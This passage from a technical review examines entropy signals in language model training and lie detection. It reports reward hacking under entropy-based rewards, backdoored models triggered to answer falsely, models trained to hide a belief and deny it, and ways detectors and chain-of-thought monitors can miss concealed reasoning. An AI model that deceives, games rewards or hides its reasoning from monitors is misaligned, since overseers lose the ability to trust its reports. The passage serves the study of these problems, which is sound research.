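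The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Both rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly. Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) states that computing self-certainty from the model being trained, instead of from a frozen copy, prevents reward hacking, in which the model earns high reward without the intended improvement. The experiments of He and colleagues suggest that this only delays reward hacking.

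When the team trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding probable responses, 22 runs strengthened its initial preference. In the other three, its most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Training on six other problems, for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, still corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. These were the same two that the earlier runs had corrected, so they were favourable test cases.

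If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy should settle at the share of problems whose initial majority answer is right. For some models, it instead collapsed almost to zero. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to coupling between problems, where an update made for one problem also changes the answers to others. In its simulations, collapse set in abruptly once the number of problems passed a critical value, and models that started out confident never collapsed. Removing the direction the updates shared prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

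This fits what He and colleagues saw with training sets of different sizes. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, whereas sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. The starting model also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR. He and colleagues present the time to collapse as a test of a model's potential that needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%, which can't be computed without them.

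An experiment by He et al. comes close to showing how training affects entropy as a sign of error. They chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, while agreement between attempts continued to rise. Errors that had varied between samples had become consistent, and semantic entropy fails to detect consistent errors. The same model improved on two other sets of mathematics problems, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have missed this. He et al. did not measure how well entropy detected errors on those two sets.

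### Why lowering and preserving entropy can both help

Entropy minimization and methods that keep entropy from collapsing, such as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, can both raise accuracy because they solve different problems. Entropy minimization makes a model give its majority answer more consistently, which improves single-attempt accuracy wherever that answer is right. Methods that preserve entropy work alongside a check for correct answers, which can reward a right answer even when it is rare.

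The reversed 60/40 case shows how entropy minimization can undermine later RLVR. At the start, the right answer has a share of 0.40, so at least one of eight attempts is right 98% of the time, and RLVR has something to reinforce. After four rounds of rewarding the majority answer, the right answer's share is 0.04 and the chance falls to 28%. A brief period of entropy minimization may therefore raise accuracy at first but leave fewer right answers for later training to reinforce. Consistent with this, the base model caught up with both EMPO and GRPO, and sometimes overtook them, when Zhang and colleagues allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem.

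When correct solutions are available, lower entropy can be desirable for another reason. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce the full range of solutions in its training examples, but passing an automatic check takes only one correct solution. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) proves that, in one setting, a model trained with a loss favouring a small set of outputs can learn to pass such a check, while ordinary fine-tuning fails. It uses an entropy penalty as a practical approximation to that loss. The verified examples determine which answers are acceptable, so the penalty doesn't have to rely on the model's own majority answer.

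### Ordering questions by semantic entropy

Some methods use entropy to organize training but still base the reward on whether the answer is correct. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) samples eight responses to each training question before training begins, computes semantic entropy over the final answers, and trains on the low-entropy half of the questions first. The full method, SENT, also penalizes changes at low-entropy tokens, most strongly at those that contribute most to entropy collapse.

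These are average accuracies over six sets of mathematics problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, calculated from 16 attempts per problem:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO with ordered questions | 42.1 |
| GRPO with token penalties | 43.3 |
| Both, with two stages (SENT) | 43.8 |
| Both, with three stages | 42.3 |

Once the token penalties were in place, ordering the questions in two stages added only 0.5 points, and ordering them in three stages reduced accuracy. The comparison with plain GRPO is more favorable to ordering, but in this experiment plain GRPO left the model worse than no training. Semantic entropy is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way rank among the easiest.

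The entropy scores come from the model before training, so the model cannot earn reward by manipulating them. But the scores may no longer describe the trained model, and the SENT experiments don't test whether entropy still predicts its errors.

### Rewarding the resolution of uncertainty

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward falls in token entropy during reasoning instead of low entropy overall. They observed that entropy drops more often and more steeply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. For a stretch of reasoning with T tokens, their score is

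Σ max(H(t−1) − H(t) − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1),

where H(t) is the entropy at token t. If five tokens have entropies of 0.2, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 nats, the two drops contribute 0.89 and 0.79, and the score is 1.68/1.79 = 0.94. A correct response earns 1 plus 0.3 times its score, up to a limit of 1.5. An incorrect response gets no bonus, so a model cannot profit from becoming certain of a wrong answer. A second phase of training rewards shorter responses.

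On the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five tests was 64.2% with GRPO and 68.4% with the best of four ERR+ runs, which averaged 66.1%. By contrast, PEAR, which penalizes average entropy during reasoning, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 82.3% to 78.2%, and on the 2024 AIME from 56.7% to 33.3%. It slightly improved two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so suppressing entropy doesn't always hurt performance.

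The bonus probably does not work as intended. After the first phase, the drops in a typical response to a school mathematics problem added up to about 281 nats over roughly 1,600 tokens. That gives a score of about 38 and a bonus of more than 11 before the cap of 0.5 is applied. Nearly every correct response would therefore receive the same reward, regardless of how its entropy changed.

The researchers also checked whether the model had learned to raise its entropy artificially so that it could lower it again. They point out that total rises and total drops stayed about equal, but this is true of any long response that begins and ends at similar entropy levels. Changes of direction fell from 1,013 to 610 per response, but responses also became 42% shorter, so the number of changes per token hardly changed. The check measures how entropy moves within responses, not whether the trained model's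 entropy still separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also use semantic entropy to train a model to decline questions it can't answer. They sample several answers to each of many questions, compute the entropy of each set of answers, and choose a threshold. The training target is the model's own answer for questions below the threshold and "I don't know" for those above it. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs. They don't need to know the correct answers, except perhaps to choose the threshold.

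In the earlier example with 100 questions, a threshold of 0.6 nats would teach the model to decline the 20 questions it answers correctly only 40% of the time, so it would also lose those correct answers. In real models, entropy separates right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly, and the procedure trains a model to keep giving the wrong answers it gives consistently.

Abstention training also changes how to interpret entropy. Consistent refusals have zero semantic entropy, so developers have to remove them before using entropy to look for errors. Entropy may work less well on the remaining answers than it did before, because the training has removed many of the uncertain cases that entropy was best at catching. To find out, the developer would need to sample the newly trained model and grade only the questions it still answers, since an AUROC measured before the training doesn't reflect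 this change.

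## Entropy and deception

A model can say something false even though it has learned the truth. If lying changed its output distribution in a consistent way, entropy could be used to detect lies with little compute. However, in an experiment on three models, telling them to state falsehoods lowered token entropy in one and raised it in the other two.

### What counts as a lie

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) applies this definition to language models. A wrong answer given out of ignorance is therefore not a lie, and neither is a false claim that the model believes. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction between lying and hallucination and notes that people often conflate them.

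Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. An actor on stage says false things without deceiving anyone, and a true statement can deceive. In an example from *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), a model playing a seller of counterfeit luxury goods suggests describing how luxurious the goods look without naming a brand, so that buyers draw the false conclusion themselves.

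A model can make the same false claim for several reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or may have a goal that the user's false belief would serve. Cooney and colleagues add that a model trained to make a false claim may come to believe it, or may produce it reflexively without any view on whether it is true.

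| Cause of the false claim | Kind of case |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the facts and writes a plausible sentence | error |
| Training taught it that the claim is true | false belief |
| Training taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex | conditioned response |
| It knows the evidence is weak but agrees with the user | lie without a further goal |
| It knows the evidence is weak and wants to keep the user engaged | strategic deception |

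The sentence can be identical in all five cases, so a detector needs other evidence, such as how the model's answers vary or what happens inside the model.

### Two opposite predictions

One argument that lying raises entropy is that a liar has to find the truth, hold it back and choose something else to say, and there is usually one truth but many falsehoods. People take longer to respond when they lie, which psychologists attribute to this extra work.

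The opposite argument is that a consistent lie lowers entropy. A lie told for a purpose is more likely to work if the model repeats the same story every time, because contradictions could expose it. Training that rewards one particular lie also concentrates probability on that lie, just as it would on a correct answer.

Suppose five models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" many times. The first four know that it is Canberra.

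| Model | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always says Canberra | 0 |
| Always says Sydney | 0 |
| Says Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time | 0.693 |
| Always lies, choosing evenly among five other cities | 1.609 |
| Doesn't know, and guesses evenly among the same five cities | 1.609 |

Answer entropy does not distinguish the model that always tells the same lie from the honest one, or the model that varies its lies from the ignorant one. Lying more can even lower answer entropy, which falls from 0.693 to zero when a model goes from lying half the time to always answering Sydney. Token entropy could still differ between the honest model and the one that repeats the same lie, because it also covers the wording and any reasoning before the answer.

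Few studies, if any, have directly tested semantic entropy on lies. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, and in a post about their paper they say they see no reason to expect different kinds of error to share a mechanism. The closest results are for honest misconceptions, on which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58.

An experiment on another question nearly produced the necessary data. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, had three models answer 210 multiple-choice questions, and analysed between 11 and 20 answers per question for each instruction. The models were right at least 99.9% of the time when told to play a truth-teller, so their answer-level entropy must have been close to zero. When told to play a liar, they chose one of the three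 wrong options 96% to 98% of the time. An even choice among these would give an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10 nats, but the paper does not report how often the models chose each wrong option.

Entropy probably rose in that experiment, because a model told to say anything false can choose among many lies. We can infer little from this about a model with one particular fact to hide.

### Token entropy under instructions to lie

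Asad and colleagues measured token entropy directly in three open models that reason before answering: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They used 100 questions from ThoughtCrime, a set of ethical dilemmas with two options each. Each model answered under five instructions, three of which asked for a factually incorrect answer.

GPT-5-Nano then read each response, including the reasoning, and flagged any in which it found evidence of an attempt to mislead. It flagged at most 1% of responses when the instructions didn't call for a falsehood, and 64% to 100% when they did. The table gives average token entropy over the whole response, in nats, calculated from the 50 most likely tokens at each position.

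| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Answer correctly and persuasively | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| State a falsehood plainly | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| State a falsehood so that it appears honest | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The same, with maximum certainty | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When the models had to state a falsehood plainly, entropy fell in Qwen and rose in GPT-OSS and GLM. The 95% confidence intervals for the change exclude zero for all three models. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a signature of deception shared across models.

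The effects are also small compared with the differences between models. Qwen had higher entropy when stating falsehoods than GPT-OSS had when answering normally, so no single entropy threshold would detect falsehoods in both. Even within Qwen, asking for a persuasive correct answer lowered entropy by about as much as asking for a falsehood that appears honest.

Response length also complicates the comparison. Under the plain-falsehood instruction, average length rose from 451 to 522 tokens for Qwen, from 485 to 665 for GPT-OSS and from 1,673 to 2,341 for GLM. Sequence entropy, roughly estimated as average length times average token entropy, therefore rose by 66% for GPT-OSS, 47% for GLM and 2% for Qwen, even though Qwen's token entropy fell.

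The result for Qwen also depends on which tokens one measures. Under the plain-falsehood instruction, the average probability of the tokens it wrote rose from 0.631 to 0.670 over the whole response but fell from 0.973 to 0.853 over the final answer alone. The final-answer comparison is less reliable, because the program could locate the final answer in only 94% and 82% of the responses.

ThoughtCrime is also an unusual test of lying, because the "factually incorrect" answer to an ethical dilemma is just the unethical option. Asad and colleagues repeated the measurements on DeceptionBench, which gives models a motive to deceive, and MASK, which pressures them to contradict known facts. The two instructions to produce honest-seeming falsehoods changed average entropy by at most 0.05 nats for Qwen and 0.03 for GLM, but raised it by 0.09 to 0.14 for GPT-OSS.

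### Token probability against reported belief

A difference in averages doesn't show whether a score can pick out individual deceptive responses. Asad and colleagues tested this on DeceptionBench and MASK, using only the two instructions that did not ask for a falsehood. Some scenarios in these benchmarks lead models to deceive even without being told to. Under the neutral instruction, GPT-5-Nano flagged 8% to 57% of responses as deceptive, depending on the model and benchmark.

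These detection tests used sampled-token probability, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote, rather than entropy, and treated a low value as a sign of deception. The two measures are related, but distributions with nearly the same expected sampled-token probability can have very different entropies. When a token is sampled from the model's distribution, its expected probability is Σ p(v)². For an even choice between two tokens, the expected probability is 0.50 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and 100 others share the rest equally, the expected probability is 0.49, but the entropy is 1.99 nats.

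The researchers compared this score with each model's reported belief. After answering, the model rated how likely its answer was to be factually correct, on a ten-point scale from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct".

| AUROC for flagged responses | Sampled-token probability | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
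| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | – | 0.677 |

Reported belief was clearly better for Qwen and GLM. Token probability was better for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, but that comparison is uncertain because it used 33 flagged responses for token probability and 27 for reported belief, and many unflagged responses had no readable belief rating.

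Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 for reported belief when they pool all five instructions. Those figures are less informative because a score can get a high AUROC just by distinguishing responses to different instructions. In the same pooled analysis, token probability had an AUROC of 0.856 for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench and 0.401 for GLM, which is worse than guessing.

Reported belief is a better indicator of deception than commitment, the paper's term for how firmly the model says it could defend its answer. When the instructions demanded maximum certainty, Qwen's average commitment to deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.08. Commitment matters because it is correlated with persuasiveness. Given two deceptive responses to the same prompt, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher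 commitment in 78% of comparisons.

The instructions alone do not explain the low belief in deceptive answers. When Qwen and GLM were shown their earlier answers in a new conversation, with only the original question, their average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for the deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

These AUROCs measure agreement with GPT-5-Nano, whose flags are imperfect. It agreed well with human annotators, but three other language models agreed with it on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 responses. GPT-5-Nano also reads the model's reasoning. A model that openly reasons about misleading someone is likely to be flagged and to report low belief, so the AUROCs may overstate performance on models that conceal their reasoning.

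The ratings are also hard to interpret when a question has no factual answer. Qwen rated its advice on selling counterfeit goods "almost certainly incorrect", but that rating may reflect the ethics of the advice more than its accuracy.

### False answers from backdoored models

Token probability did better on models with a backdoor, which were trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when a message contained a trigger (a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp). Asad and colleagues took these models from Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors by Kretschmar and colleagues. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyse.

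In five of the six, token probability separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98, and in four of those it beat reported belief. For Gemma 3 27B with the timestamp trigger, token probability scored 0.98 and reported belief 0.81. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B with the female-name trigger, token probability scored 0.45 and reported belief 0.53.

These results are weak evidence about lying, because the models may not have known that their answers were false. That Qwen model gave its false answers an average belief of 0.87, almost the same as the 0.89 it gave its correct ones. GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers as deceptive across the six combinations. Every false answer in the comparison also came from a prompt with a trigger and every correct one from a prompt without, so some of the difference in token probability could be a reaction to the trigger.

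### Four lie detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors, none of which uses output entropy.

- The chain-of-thought judge is a second language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the model's reasoning and answer, without the instruction to lie, and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe is a classifier that reads hidden states while the model gives its answer. The researchers trained it on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions.
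- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the hidden state at the "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. For each one, it takes the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", then feeds the 50 differences into a logistic regression.

The last method uses the token probabilities of answers to later questions, so it does not test the entropy of the lie itself. It also uses information that entropy discards. A difference of +2 means the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.88, and a difference of −2 means it says "no" with the same probability. The entropy is 0.365 nats in both cases, but the classifier treats them as opposites.

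The first test used 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers selected trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, then gave each model one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detection accuracy and an index of general ability.

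The second test used 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each version was trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version treats the user as a woman, so it uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it.

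The table gives medians for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
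| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained models. The thresholds explain part of the drop. They were set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer separated them.

Training also doesn't fully explain the poor results. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also performed poorly when the researchers instilled the hidden belief about gender with a prompt instead of training, so both detectors seem to struggle with this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is the more likely cause of its decline.

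The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the remaining lies were ones that a reader of the reasoning could recognize.

### Establishing what a model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies, so they must know what the model believes. Entropy cannot show whether a false answer is a lie, because a false belief can also produce consistent answers.

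Smith and colleagues show how hard it is to obtain such examples. Some apparent deception is probably only a conditioned response. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without forming any idea of what its owner thinks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To look for the difference, researchers can change what the other party knows and check whether the behaviour adapts.

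Role-play also makes it doubtful that every answer MASK counts as dishonest is deceptive. One MASK scenario casts the model as a guard who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a passage of narrative prose, describing the guard's posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have treated the exchange as fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone. Most of the newer and larger models that Smith and colleagues questioned found the MASK prompts implausible as real instructions.

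A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but it did not when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

Even an apparently clear case of deception can have another explanation. In some Liars' Bench questions, the user asks for a single-letter answer and claims that the correct one will help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then said that it had done so deliberately. Since it told the user this, it probably did not mean to deceive them.

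Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore tested their own models on new tasks where the hidden belief would matter. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. An earlier model by other researchers, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

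This kind of checking is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that existing methods can detect. A detector that passes such tests might still miss lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or other behaviour.

### What each alternative can detect

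A model's reported belief is the easiest alternative to use, but a model that lies about a fact could also lie about its belief. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate their reports.

Reading the chain of thought can give stronger evidence, because it sometimes includes an explicit statement of intent to mislead. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Smith and colleagues warn that future models may deceive without writing out their plans, encode their reasoning, or reason in hidden states instead of text. Cooney and colleagues did not tell their models to hide anything from the judge, so their results do not show how well the judge would perform on a model that tried to.

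Activation probes don't rely on what the model writes, but their published results can be fragile. The Apollo probe's developers reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest responses. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. According to their review, the probe and the unrelated-questions method were also close to chance in many Liars' Bench settings.

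A probe may also detect something other than lying. Asad and colleagues trained one on the hidden states of models judging whether finished responses were deceptive, and it had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. It did no better than randomly chosen directions when applied to hidden states from when the models were writing such responses, so there was no evidence that it could catch deception as it happened.

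Some of the best probe-like results come from very small tests. *Rift* (2026) had two models play a bluffing game in which they made up their own lies about facts they knew. An internal signal called residual rank was higher for every lie than for the true answer to the same question, even when the model was told to make the lie sound natural. The test covered 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other. The true answers came from a different game, in which the model was helping a teammate, so the signal may partly reflect the difference between the two prompts.

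Reasoning length is the simplest of these signals and the closest to the idea that lying takes extra work. Some companies hide a model's reasoning but still report how many tokens it used. Morales and colleagues had three models play a truth-teller, a liar and a speaker who does not care whether statements are true. All three models used more reasoning tokens as the liar than as the truth-teller.

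| | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens, truth-teller compared with liar | 10.3% fewer | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
| Reasoning tokens, truth-teller compared with indifferent speaker | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |
| Correct answers by the indifferent speaker | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

The figures for Gemma leave out responses with no reasoning, which made up 28.4% of its truth-teller responses and 5.8% of its liar responses.

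Long reasoning is not specific to lying. When GPT-OSS played the indifferent speaker, it gave the right answer 76.1% of the time but reasoned for as long as when it lied. Some of the extra tokens may come from working out how to play an unusual role, since the models do this in some of their reasoning. A model that lies on its own initiative has no such role to interpret, so it might not reason for longer.

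Morales and colleagues compared only group averages and did not test whether length could identify individual lies. A detector would also have to account for question difficulty, since a hard question can require long reasoning from an honest model too.
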